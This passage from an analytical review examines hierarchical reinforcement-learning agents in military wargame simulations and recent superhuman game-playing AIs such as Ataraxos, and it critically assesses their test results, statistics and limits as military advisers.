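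Black's framework therefore trains the levels in sequence. Operators learn first, and the program then freezes their networks so that they stop changing. Managers learn next, above the frozen operators, and commanders learn last.

But to save computing time, Black didn't fully follow this plan. He trained his managers to direct operators that followed the Pass-Agg script, and his commanders to direct a scripted manager with Pass-Agg operators. The learned operators trained for 10 million steps and most of the learned managers for 5 million. The commanders trained for only 1 million because their games took so long to run.

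The scripted subordinates were stable, but the managers would command different ones in the finished system. Black acknowledges that this tuned the managers to a single kind of operator. Pass-Agg units fall back towards a city when the enemy is stronger, so a manager might learn that it can safely send a weak group into a dangerous area. If the finished system selects an operator behaviour that heads for the nearest enemy, the same order could destroy the group. The complete hierarchy lost heavily to Pass-Agg, but Black's tests don't show whether this mismatch was the cause.

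The learned operators' training also differed from the full game in that they trained on 5×5 boards with nothing beyond the edge. In the full game, enemies can enter that 5×5 area from outside, where the operators can't see them.

Black describes a two-level agent that Wang and colleagues trained for a hexagon-based wargame. The upper level first trained with subordinates that followed hand-written rules. Once the lower level had learned enough, the two levels were trained alternately, with one frozen while the other learned. Alternating lets the upper level adapt to the subordinates it will actually command, but it requires repeated rounds of training.

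Levy and colleagues trained all levels at once in grid worlds and robot simulations by rewriting the orders after each attempt. If a manager tells its subordinate to reach point A and the subordinate ends up at point B, the manager learns from the episode as if it had ordered B. It can then learn which goals are worth setting even while its subordinates are still bad at reaching them. This method may work less well in a battle, because a unit that misses its objective has often also lost strength or exposed its neighbours.

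### Good plans that a hierarchy rules out

Even with perfect training, a hierarchy may miss the best plan because it restricts the agent to a set of options. Such an agent can do at most as well as one that can choose any action. Sutton and colleagues show this in another building with four rooms, where the options lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. These options make planning very fast when the goal is a doorway, because estimates spread a room at a time instead of a square at a time. But planning with the doorway options alone can't completely solve the task if the goal is in the middle of a room, since none of them leads there.

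Sutton and colleagues fixed this by letting the agent choose ordinary actions as well as options, and planning was still faster than with ordinary actions alone. Black's managers, however, can't send one operator to one hexagon, and all three operators under a manager receive the same objective area. Suppose a city lies in one corner of the operating area and a damaged enemy unit in the opposite corner. The best plan may be to leave one operator in the city and send two after the enemy, but the manager can't order this. Another of the commander's managers could take on one of the jobs, but it would have to bring its whole group.

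The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich distinguished two standards for judging a hierarchical agent. A *hierarchically optimal* agent gets the highest score possible within the limits of its hierarchy. In a *recursively optimal* agent, each level does its own task as well as it can, given the levels below it, but without regard to what the levels above must do next. For example, three operators might clear their area with minimal losses but finish on the side farthest from their next objective. If clearing the area was their whole task, they did it perfectly, but an attack that had slightly heavier losses and ended on the near side might have won the battle.

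Black's method could achieve at most recursive optimality, because his operators never learn what order will come next. Black and Darken accept that the best solution to the divided problem may not be the best solution to the original one.

The condensed views also make a plan's predicted value less reliable. Sutton and colleagues point out that if an agent correctly predicts where its options lead and what reward they earn, a plan made from those options will achieve its predicted value. This is generally not guaranteed when the agent plans with a simplified picture of the state, even if its predictions are correct for that picture. Black's commanders and managers simplify both their choices and what they observe. A commander might therefore choose the area it rates highest of its nine and still get a worse result than it predicted.

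Sutton and colleagues propose reducing the loss from commitment by having the agent check at every step whether it would do better to continue its current option or choose again. They prove that switching whenever the alternative has a higher value can't make the agent worse off, provided it knows the true values. In Black's design, a commander whose city falls on turn 5 can't move its managers to a different operating area until turn 21. With an interruption rule, the commander could respond at once, but it would have to rely on estimated values, and Black's score predictions are least accurate at the commander's level.

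## What have hierarchical agents achieved in combat simulations?

In experiments at the Naval Postgraduate School, trained hierarchical agents have beaten a simple script only from starting positions they had practised. In larger battles with new starting positions, they have lost heavily to the script. Hierarchies have done better in simulated air combat, though with only a few aircraft on each side.

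The school's earliest experiment is in Patrick Rood's 2022 thesis, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy*. Rood compared how well a feudal hierarchy and a standard RL agent played increasingly complicated wargames, and what resources each took to train. The feudal agent did not meet the needs of large wargames.

Black also tried giving units a set of behaviours to switch between and, separately, putting units that follow fixed rules under a learned manager. He then built a three-level system that drew on both approaches.

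### Switching between behaviours

In his first test, which had no chain of command, Black examined whether an agent would fight better if it could switch among several ready-made behaviours. Every level of his later system makes its choices this way.

Each battle took place on a 5×5 board with one city and two to four units per side, and each side had five turns. Every game began from a new random position, and red always followed the Pass-Agg script.

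Blue had eight behaviours. Four were scripts: Pass-Agg itself, a version that always defends (Pass), a version that always attacks (Agg), and Burt-Plus, which attacks the weakest enemy in reach and considers where friendly units are. The other four were DQN agents, each trained for 2 million steps. RL-Boron learned from a general-purpose reward based on the game score. Black trained each of the other three for a particular style. RL-Scotty keeps its units together near cities and masses its attacks on single enemies, RL-S-Killer does damage regardless of the consequences, and RL-S-City holds cities and attacks only enemies that come within range.

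Before each unit moves, a selector picks the behaviour with the highest predicted score. Black rejected the more common method of averaging models' outputs because the average of two sensible moves can be a bad move. For example, if one behaviour would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average would run into it.

He scored every behaviour, and every selector, over 100,000 games:

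| Behaviour | Mean score when used alone | Share of choices by the selector over all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Burt-Plus | 80.3 | 11.0% |
| Pass | 75.0 | 31.3% |
| Pass-Agg | 69.0 | 7.3% |
| Agg | 43.0 | 26.0% |
| RL-Boron | 21.8 | 18.3% |
| RL-Scotty | −11.5 | 1.3% |
| RL-S-Killer | −18.2 | 2.9% |
| RL-S-City | −103.3 | 1.9% |

A selector choosing among Pass-Agg, Pass and Agg scored 82.8. Adding Burt-Plus raised the score to 93.8, and adding RL-Boron and RL-Scotty as well raised it to 125.5. The selector with all eight behaviours scored 130.5, about 50 points more than Burt-Plus alone.

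About 37 of the 50 points came only after Black added the learned behaviours, even though the selector chose scripts 75.6% of the time and each learned behaviour was worse on its own than the worst script.

A selector can outscore every behaviour it chooses from because it can switch between them during a game. Suppose defending for the rest of the game would earn 100 points and attacking would earn 60. The selector defends. Two moves later an enemy unit is badly weakened. Attacking would now earn 130 points and defending 110, so the selector attacks. It finishes with more points than either behaviour would have earned if used throughout. If the predictions were exact, an agent that switched like this could never do worse on average than its best single behaviour. A behaviour that is poor in most positions can still help if the selector recognises the few positions that suit it.

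The predictions are far from exact, however, and Black concedes that some choices of the weakest behaviours may be prediction errors. His significance test found no clear difference between the selector that chose among six behaviours and the one that chose among eight. So the experiment supports adding RL-Boron and RL-Scotty, but does not clearly support adding the last two specialists.

Black and Darken report a 62.6% improvement over the best single behaviour. This percentage means little, because a score of zero isn't an even match. Pass-Agg scores 69 against itself, and measured from there, the same improvement would be over 400%. The improvement is better expressed as 50 points, or half the strength of one infantry unit.

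The selector also had the advantage of facing only Pass-Agg in the test, because its prediction networks had learned from games against that same opponent. Its predictions could be worse against a different opponent, even if the behaviours themselves stayed the same.

### A learned manager over scripted units

In the hybrid agent, each learned manager sends three units to one of 49 areas, where they fight by the fixed rules of Pass-Agg. The boards were 10×10, with one or two cities, and each side had six or nine units and 20 turns.

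Black trained five managers for 10 million steps each. Each manager played repeatedly from its own set of ten starting positions. He used only ten because early trials suggested that learning from fresh positions would take much more training. He then tested each manager in 100,000 games from the ten positions it had trained on. For comparison, he also ran the plain script and an RL agent that chose every unit's moves directly.

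| Set of starting positions | Script | Unit-level RL | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 |
| Mean of the rows | 44.8 | −603.4 | 490.0 |

The hybrid outscored the script in all five sets, by between 130 and 735 points. Black gives the script's overall mean as −0.904, but his five rows average 44.8, so the hybrid's average lead is about 445 points, not 491.

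The 100,000 games make these results look more certain than they are. Combat outcomes in Atlatl are not random, and the script's only random choice is which adjacent enemy to attack. Most of the games must therefore have been near-repeats of ten battles, and playing more of them can't show how a manager would perform in a different battle. If we treat each manager as a single observation, the standard error of the average lead is about 123 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 100 to 790. The hybrid is probably better than the script from positions it was trained on, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

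It is also unclear what the managers learned. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) gives the scoring rules for this experiment. A side that controls the only city on the board earns 24 points per phase, and it keeps control after its unit leaves until an enemy unit moves in. Over 40 phases the city is worth up to 960 points, while destroying all nine enemy units is worth 900. A manager could therefore gain hundreds of points by learning, for each of ten familiar positions, how to get a unit into the city early and keep the enemy out. That skill is useful but much narrower than operational planning.

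The comparison with unit-level RL is weaker still. Black gave that agent the full view of the board, which had done much worse than the local view in his earlier experiment. The agents also trained for the same number of steps, but one step was a single unit's move for the unit-level agent and an order to three units for the manager, so the managers presumably trained on several times as many complete games. These differences make it hard to tell how much of the hybrid's lead of almost 1,100 points over the unit-level agent comes from hierarchy.

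The 2025 paper repeats much of the dissertation's text. Its abstract describes the hybrid as "robust, adaptable, and effective" but omits that each manager encountered only ten starting positions. Because the managers had already seen every test position, the results don't show that the hybrid is adaptable.

### What happened from new positions

Black reports that he could not train a manager of this design to beat the script from fresh starting positions. The three-level system needed a manager that could handle such positions, because no one can predict what its part of the larger board will look like. He therefore simplified the problem by cutting the manager's choices from 49 areas to nine and giving it a coarser view.

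He trained seven such managers with different rewards and compared them with five scripted managers, in 10,000 games each on 10×10 boards. The best scripted manager, which puts cities first, scored 195. A "balanced" script, which targets unoccupied cities, then enemy-held cities, then enemy units, scored 167. The best learned manager scored 53. The one with the general-purpose reward scored 0.4, although the same kind had averaged 490 from practised positions.

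From new positions, a few hand-written rules about where to send units beat every trained manager. This ranking is more informative than the drop from 490 to 0.4, which isn't a direct measure of failure to generalise because the two experiments used different forces.

Three of the seven learned managers beat, by at least 50 points, a script that always ordered its units to stay where they were, which scored −51. The other four scored close to the script or worse.

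Learning looked better at the other two levels. On 5×5 boards with new positions, the best of 11 unit behaviours was learned and scored 144, compared with 113 for Pass-Agg. At the commander's level, on 20×20 boards, every behaviour lost badly, but the three learned commanders scored between −391 and −554, while the four scripted ones scored between −784 and −1,066. Black had good reason to hope that a system with a selector at each level would pick the best available behaviour and do better than any fixed combination.

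### The three-level system

Black tested the complete system in 10,000 games on 20×20 boards, with between nine and 27 units per side, again against Pass-Agg and from new positions. He also ran a partial ablation, in which he replaced the selectors at some levels with a single script or learned behaviour. The main results, rounded to whole points, were:

| Commanders | Managers | Units | Mean score |
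|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pass-Agg | 94 |
| City-first script | City-first script | City-first script | −9 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Pass-Agg | −152 |
| Balanced script | Selector | Pass-Agg | −278 |
| City-first script | City-first script | Selector | −908 |
| Balanced script | Selector | Selector | −916 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Selector | −921 |
| Selector | Selector | Selector | −949 |
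| Learned (city reward) | Learned (city reward) | Learned (city reward) | −1,670 |
| Balanced script | City-first script | Learned (general-purpose reward) | −1,699 |

No hierarchical arrangement beat the plain script. The full system finished 1,043 points behind it, and the standard errors are all about 12 points or less, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Black acknowledges in the abstract that initial tests showed no improvement, but this understates the result.

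He offers several explanations. He had tuned each component separately and never retuned them together. A poor order from a commander can put managers in an unusual position, where they also give poor orders, so errors may build up down the hierarchy. The managers had fewer choices and a coarser view than in the hybrid experiment. The board was four times as large, and the starting positions were new.

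All of these are plausible, but his table makes some of them much more important than others. We can get from the plain script to the full system by changing one thing at a time:

- Placing balanced scripted commanders and managers above the Pass-Agg units costs 246 points.
- Replacing the units' script with the selector costs another 769.
- Replacing the managers' script with the selector gains 5.
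- Replacing the commanders' script with the selector costs 33.

Almost three quarters of the loss comes from the change to the units. The result doesn't depend much on who commands them. The same change causes a loss of 638 points under managers that use the selector and 899 under the city-first scripts. Errors by the commander can't explain this loss, because the commander followed the same script before and after each change.

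The selector's failure is striking because Pass-Agg was one of its 11 available behaviours, and choosing it every time would presumably have matched the scripted arrangement's −152. The selector must have repeatedly chosen worse behaviours instead.

The most likely reason is that both the learned units and the networks that predict their scores were trained on isolated 5×5 boards. In the large battle, enemies arrive from outside the 5×5 area and the fight continues after one side has cleared it, so a prediction of the final score that was reasonable on the small board may be badly wrong. The clearest sign of this is the general-purpose learned unit, which was the best of the 11 behaviours on its own board but, under scripted commanders and managers, produced the worst score of any arrangement in the test.

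Training better commanders would therefore not have been enough to fix the system. The operators needed to train in the larger battle, under a manager and with enemies outside their area.

Learning can't explain the first 246 points, because that step involves none. The units follow Pass-Agg in both cases, but under a hierarchy they must go where they are sent and decide how to fight using only information from their own area. Plain Pass-Agg compares the strength of the two whole armies before choosing to attack or defend. With only local information, a unit may attack when its army is losing or fall back when its army is winning. Rigid orders may also lower the score, since a commander can change its orders only once in the game.

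The city-first scripts lost less, finishing 103 points behind plain Pass-Agg. Black interprets their relative success as a sign that simple strategies with a clear focus do well in complex settings, but the scoring could explain it more simply. If cities earned the same points here as in the hybrid experiment, holding one city for all 80 phases would be worth 1,920 points, more than destroying 19 enemy units. An agent that always heads for cities would do well under that rule, whether or not its strategy would make sense under a different one.

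### Hierarchies in air combat

Hierarchical RL has a better record in simulated dogfights. Lockheed Martin built an agent called PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of Maneuvers) for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) credit the agent with outperforming human pilots in simulated air combat. Black and Darken borrowed PHANG-MAN's use of a network to select among specialised policies and its separate training for each level.

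Those trials were duels between single aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues extended the approach to teams of three, with a mix of F-16s and slower A-4 Skyhawks. They used JSBSim, an open-source simulator that models flight in realistic detail.

Each type of aircraft has three low-level policies, which control the stick, rudder, throttle and cannon:

- *Engage* earns a small reward at each step for a good position behind the enemy, with the aircraft's nose pointing at it.
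- *Attack* earns between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with more points for a shot from directly behind.
- *Defend* earns a reward for putting more distance between itself and the enemy.

All three policies lose 5 points if the aircraft crashes or an opponent shoots it down, and a small amount for every shot. A high-level policy, which Selmonaj and colleagues call the commander, chooses among the three. The commander has a simpler reward of 1 to 5 points for a kill and −5 for a loss.

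The low-level policies train in duels against increasingly skilled opponents. The first opponent flies to random points, the second flies at them, the third is a copy of themselves, and the last is a random mixture of earlier policies. Selmonaj and colleagues then freeze these policies and train the commander in three-against-three battles. They report that the hierarchy sped up learning and improved combat performance.

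Two differences from Black's system probably help. First, the air commander trains with the same subordinates it will later direct, while Black trained his managers over scripts and then gave them a selector to command. Second, the air commander trains in the large fight, even though its subordinates trained in duels, so it can learn that "attack" works less well when a second enemy is nearby. Black's unit-level selector couldn't adapt in this way, because he used its predictions from small boards unchanged on the large one.

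The air commander can also correct its mistakes quickly. It chooses again after at most 15 low-level steps, or sooner if an aircraft is lost. If each low-level step is one simulator step of 0.01 seconds, an order lasts at most 0.15 seconds. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar design in which certain events, such as an aircraft coming within 5 km of the edge of the map, also trigger a new decision. By contrast, Black's commander has to wait 40 phases whatever happens.

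But "commander" is a misleading name for such an agent. It makes a separate choice for each aircraft, based on that aircraft, its two nearest opponents and its nearest friendly aircraft. It doesn't divide a force between objectives or hold anything in reserve. It is more like Black's selector on the 5×5 board than his commander. Its success is evidence that an agent can learn which tactic to use in a small fight, but much weaker evidence that an agent can learn to run a battle.

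The realism is also uneven. The flight model is detailed, but an aircraft in an opponent's firing zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step, or 96% over two steps. The zone extends 3.5 km, and there are no missiles. Under these rules, a fight depends heavily on which aircraft points its nose at the other first. The commander trained against policies from the same programme, so a good record against them doesn't show how it would do against an unfamiliar opponent or a human pilot.

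Selmonaj and colleagues have run their trained agents in VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulation tool, by linking it to their own environment. This is a useful step towards richer scenarios because researchers don't have to rebuild the agents for each new simulation, but it doesn't make the agents' tactics more reliable in those scenarios.

### Language models as commanders

A large language model could serve as the upper level without training for the task. It already has some general knowledge of plans and objectives, and it can read orders and rules of engagement written in plain language. Learned policies could then handle the fast, repetitive decisions at the lower level. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) uses this combination of language-model planning and RL execution in games.

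*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a hierarchical agent that defends computer networks. In each, a planner chooses targets and an executor chooses actions. The first version uses learned policies for both roles, the second replaces the learned planner with a language model but keeps the learned executor, and the third uses language models for both. The environment, reward and division of work are the same throughout, so a difference in results should come from the type of planner and executor.

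Black's ablation would have benefited from this kind of discipline, because he left out many combinations and sometimes changed two levels at once. The cyber experiment also left out a combination, a learned planner with a language-model executor. Its results would not transfer directly, because defending a network is a different task from fighting a battle.

A language-model commander would also face the problem that hurt Black's system. It hasn't been trained with its subordinates, so it couldn't account for which orders they carry out well. It might order a textbook flanking move that its units have never learned to perform. A learned planner can at least detect such weaknesses during training, because it loses points whenever it gives an order that its units can't execute.

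### Which kind of hierarchy has worked

In all the successful designs, the subordinates behaved the same way in testing as in training. They were scripts in the hybrid agent and frozen policies in air combat, so the lower level doesn't have to be scripted as long as the level above has learned how it behaves. Black's full system did not meet this condition, and its results were very poor.

The successful experiments were also much smaller, so this pattern isn't proof. The selector worked with up to four units per side, the air commander with three aircraft and the hybrid agent with nine units, while the full system had up to 27. Familiar starting positions also helped the hybrid agent. The full system might have failed at its larger scale and from unfamiliar starting positions even if every level had trained with the right subordinates.

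Testing a learned commander above balanced scripted managers and Pass-Agg units would help to separate these explanations. Black trained his commanders to direct that combination, but his final test never paired a learned commander with it. This arrangement is the closest large-scale equivalent of the hybrid agent, and there was reason to try it, since even the weakest learned commander had beaten the best scripted one by about 230 points in an earlier test. That result is hard to interpret, however, because the balanced scripted commander scored −792 in the earlier test but −152 in the final test with balanced managers and Pass-Agg units, which suggests that its subordinates in the earlier test were different.

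If the 230-point advantage carried over in full, a learned commander above scripted managers and units would score about 80. That would be by far the best result for any three-level system that includes learning, and roughly equal to Pass-Agg's score without a hierarchy.

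## How close is any AI to superhuman play in a realistic wargame?

No AI has publicly shown superhuman play in a realistic wargame. But agents without a hierarchy of command have recently beaten the best human players in simpler war-themed games with hidden information. A Marine Corps tournament starting in December 2026 will test an AI against service members in a much more detailed simulation.

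### What a superhuman claim needs

A superhuman agent is reliably better than the best human players at a stated game under stated rules. Beating a script doesn't meet this standard. Even if Black's three-level system had defeated the script Pass-Agg, we wouldn't know how it compared with a competent officer, because the officer might also defeat Pass-Agg easily.

The exact rules matter because a simplified version may leave out the hardest part of a game. An AI beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but they played without the bidding (Clubic, *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*).

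The match also has to be long enough to rule out luck. The Chinese agent Prophet 1.0 beat top human teams three to one. If that score means three wins in four games, an agent only as good as its opponents would do at least that well 31% of the time.

A fair comparison also requires both sides to have similar information and time. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of the real-time strategy game StarCraft II in matches published in 2019. But that version could see the whole visible map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. A later version with a camera and limits on its speed reached the game's top league, which is impressive but isn't the same as beating the best players.

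### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board, and the players then take turns moving one piece. Each player can see where the opponent's pieces are, but a piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. The higher-ranked piece usually wins a fight, and capturing the flag wins the game. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces.

Google DeepMind's agent DeepNash played at an expert but not superhuman level. The company reported that DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on the Gravon platform and ranked in the all-time top three there (Google DeepMind, 2022).

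*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the stronger result. Its agent, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 85%, almost the same as DeepNash, but against perhaps the best player ever rather than a range of experts.

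The match conditions favoured Niemeijer. The researchers spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, and they told him that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to his play. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Both sides played under the host website's usual time limits, and Ataraxos averaged about 1.26 seconds per move.

Luck is a poor explanation for the result. If the two sides had been equal, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn would have been about 1 in 3,900. This calculation treats the games as independent. They weren't, because Niemeijer could change his strategy between games, but that should have helped him.

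Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports 39 wins and two losses against top-level players, but Sokota and colleagues say only that the games were open to people attending the championship. The match with Niemeijer is therefore much better evidence of superhuman play.

### How Ataraxos learned and chose its moves

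Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, without human examples. When information is hidden, self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat rock will favour paper, then scissors to beat its own paper, then rock again. Sokota and colleagues reduced this problem by pulling the agent towards random play. They started with a strong pull and large changes to the agent's policy, then gradually reduced both. When the pull was reduced too quickly, the agent improved rapidly at first, but then stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

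A separate network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move in the match, Ataraxos used it to generate plausible versions of the board. It then tried candidate moves on these boards, playing up to 40 moves ahead for both sides, and estimated how good the resulting positions were. It shifted its probabilities towards the moves that did best and picked a move at random according to those probabilities.

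These trial games assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. This worked against Niemeijer. But if an AI military adviser made the same assumption, an officer who asked how an enemy would respond to a plan would get a prediction of how the AI itself would respond in the enemy's place.

Training Ataraxos took a week on 16 high-end graphics processors, plus four days on four more processors for its guessing network. According to Infobae, this cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at current prices. Part of the saving came from faster software, but Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many practice games as DeepNash.

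### Fog of war and long games

In Stratego, players can see where the enemy's pieces are but not what they are. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, the enemy's position and the distribution of its army are both hidden. Players see only the squares they own and adjacent squares, plus a scoreboard that shows roughly how much land and how many troops the enemy has. A game can easily last a thousand moves, with hundreds of legal choices for each.

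Straka and Schmid, in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their agent reached first place on a public leaderboard of over 5,000 players. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the project, gives the agent's record against the top two humans as 199 wins and 70 losses, a 74% win rate. Over 269 games, chance could shift that rate by only a few percentage points. It is harder to tell how much of the agent's advantage comes from strategy, because the game also rewards quick and precise movement at close quarters, which is obviously easier for a machine.

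Chess has a similar variant, in which players can't see the whole board. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro as the first superhuman AI for it, after tests against human players, including the world's best. Hidden information alone therefore no longer prevents an AI from playing a game at a superhuman level.

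These results also complicate the case for hierarchy. Neither Ataraxos nor the Generals.io agent has a commander that gives orders to subordinates, though Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them. Both agents handle longer games than Black's hybrid agent played, with far more possible moves at each step, and those games hide information that Atlatl shows to players.

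One large difference is the amount of training. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion steps and the Generals.io agent on 260 billion, while Black typically trained an agent on 10 million. The Stratego simulator runs on graphics processors, and its designers aimed for about 10 million board updates per second. At that speed, it could produce as many steps in about a second as one of Black's agents trained on in total. The newer agents also used different networks and learning methods, so the amount of training may not explain the whole gap. But an ordinary agent might well master Atlatl if someone built a fast enough version of the simulator.

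A realistic simulation is harder to speed up because it has to calculate much more than which piece has the higher rank. If it ran at 1,000 steps per second, a single copy would need more than six years to produce 208 billion steps, and 100 copies would need about 24 days. A hierarchy could still help here if it let agents learn from fewer steps.

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". ABC Color's *Un modelo de IA se impone a los mejores jugadores* (2026) reports that the researchers see military manoeuvres as a possible future use, but one of them, Gabriele Farina, says in RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* that there is still a long way to go.

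### Marines against a machine

The Marine Corps University's "Mindgame" tournament will use Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame with detailed models of ships, aircraft and their sensors. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition*, the Corps' Warfighting Laboratory has used it since January 2020 to test operating concepts and proposed changes to the force. Velazquez's *Automation of Wargaming Capabilities* explains that the software can also run without a display for large-scale analysis and machine learning.

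The AI opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company that Sandholm founded. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, quotes an announcement that calls the event a step towards "integrating Super Intelligence into wargaming". Harper notes that "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so the phrase isn't a claim of superhuman play. According to the announcement, the opponent isn't scripted and adjusts its strategy during the game.

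MeriTalk's *Marine Corps' New 'Fight Club' Pits Humans Against AI* describes a tournament with two scenarios, a drone swarm attack and a battle between carrier strike groups. The tournament runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. Participants must complete at least five games in each scenario to qualify for the final standings. The organisers will average each player's five best scores in each scenario and combine the two averages.

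This is a reasonable way to run a contest between people, but the standings will be a poor measure of the AI. Suppose a player's scores typically vary by 30 points from game to game. After 20 games in a scenario, the average of the five best will be roughly 36 points above the player's true average, even if the player hasn't improved. Someone who plays only five games gets no such boost. Judging the AI would require the organisers to publish the results of every game.

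They would also need to show how strong the players are. MeriTalk reports that applicants who have used Command will get preference, but people willing to learn it can also apply. Beating people who are still learning the software wouldn't show much about an AI's strategy. The best players should face each other as well as the AI. They should also play both sides of each scenario, because one side may have an advantage, as blue seems to in Atlatl.

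A good comparison requires the AI to get the same sensor reports as its opponents and to have no unfair advantage in giving orders. A person who has to click through menus to redirect 40 drones may lose to a program that has a worse plan but carries it out instantly. That speed might be a real advantage for an autonomous force, but a win that depends on it is weak evidence that the program would give a commander good advice.

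### Strong agents with exploitable flaws

Even a convincing win over the best humans wouldn't show that an agent plays well in every position. Suppose people playing rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A program that always plays paper wins half its games against them and loses a quarter, but anyone who notices the pattern can beat it every time by playing scissors.

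In theory, the remedy is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a symmetric two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option at random with equal probability. The *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* walkthrough explains that nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for a game as large as Generals.io. Its agent can only approximate one, which can leave weaknesses that opponents could exploit.

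An early version of the agent had an obvious weakness. It learned to gather its army and attack at every opportunity, which took it into the top 100 players, but players who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could beat it. Self-play had kept rewarding aggression because the agent rarely met an opponent that punished these attacks.

The most striking flaws appeared in Go, where programs had been far stronger than any human for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) describes an attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late. Amateur players could learn to use the same trick.

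The attacker was not good at Go in general. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions that would lose against relative newcomers but easily defeat a strong AI. This helps explain why self-play did not reveal the problem. KataGo had learned mainly by playing copies of itself, which were strong players, and strong players have little reason to enter such positions.

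Training an AI against known attacks may not fix the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested several defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence, often with variations on the same encirclement.

Niemeijer's 20 games look like a good test of Ataraxos's strength but a weak search for its flaws. If Ataraxos had a fatal weakness that came up by chance in one game in 1,000, 20 games would have only a 2% chance of exposing it. Niemeijer was looking for weaknesses, which improves the odds. But an attacking program can play millions of games against a frozen copy of Ataraxos and keep whatever works, including moves that no sensible player would try.

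An adviser with this kind of hidden flaw might rate a disastrous plan highly, and an enemy who got a copy of the adviser could search for such plans in advance.

Mindgame may be better for finding flaws than for measuring average strength. Only the five best scores in each scenario count, so players can experiment for four months and lose many games without penalty. If several of them suddenly start winning in the same odd way, the developers will learn more from that than from the final standings.

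### Specialised agents or general models?

The superhuman agents for Stratego, Generals.io and fog-of-war chess each play only one game. Even Sokota and colleagues, who used the same techniques for several games, built a separate agent for each. One of those games was a Stratego variant with eight pieces per side, in which their agent won all four of its 50-game series against leading players.

The training methods, however, are becoming more general. Straka and Schmid used a standard learning method without the imitation of human games, extra rewards or pool of varied opponents that earlier work had relied on. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* reports a broader comparison by Max Rudolph and colleagues, in which methods designed around game theory did not outperform general-purpose ones over more than 7,000 training runs. The "generalists" here are learning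 algorithms, so the finding doesn't show that a general model such as a chatbot would play these games well.

Meta's Cicero, which uses a language model to negotiate in the board game Diplomacy, is the closest to a general model in this group. It finished in the top 10% of players in an online league. According to Clubic, its creator described it as human-level, not superhuman.

For a fixed scenario with a fast simulator, a specialised agent is therefore more likely than a general model to reach superhuman play first. It can practise that one battle billions of times, and the results from Stratego and Generals.io don't suggest that it would need broad knowledge of the world. A general model has better prospects when the scenario keeps changing. Ataraxos needed a week of training for one fixed set of rules, but a planning staff may receive a new map, a new ally and a new political restriction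 on the same day.

The two approaches may also merge. In Mindgame, Strategy Robot's agent will play the games, and a language model will discuss them with the players afterward. Farina told MIT News that he hopes strategic reasoning algorithms will become part of AI more broadly. If that happens, a general model could use a specialist system's search to choose a plan and then explain it, although a fluent explanation wouldn't improve the plan.

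## Does winning in a simulation make the advice good for war?

An agent could beat every human player at a combat simulation and still recommend bad plans for a war. It optimizes only its score, and it has learned what works under one set of rules, against the opponents and in the situations it trained on. Black accepts that wargames can't predict or fully replicate real events.

### The price of a city

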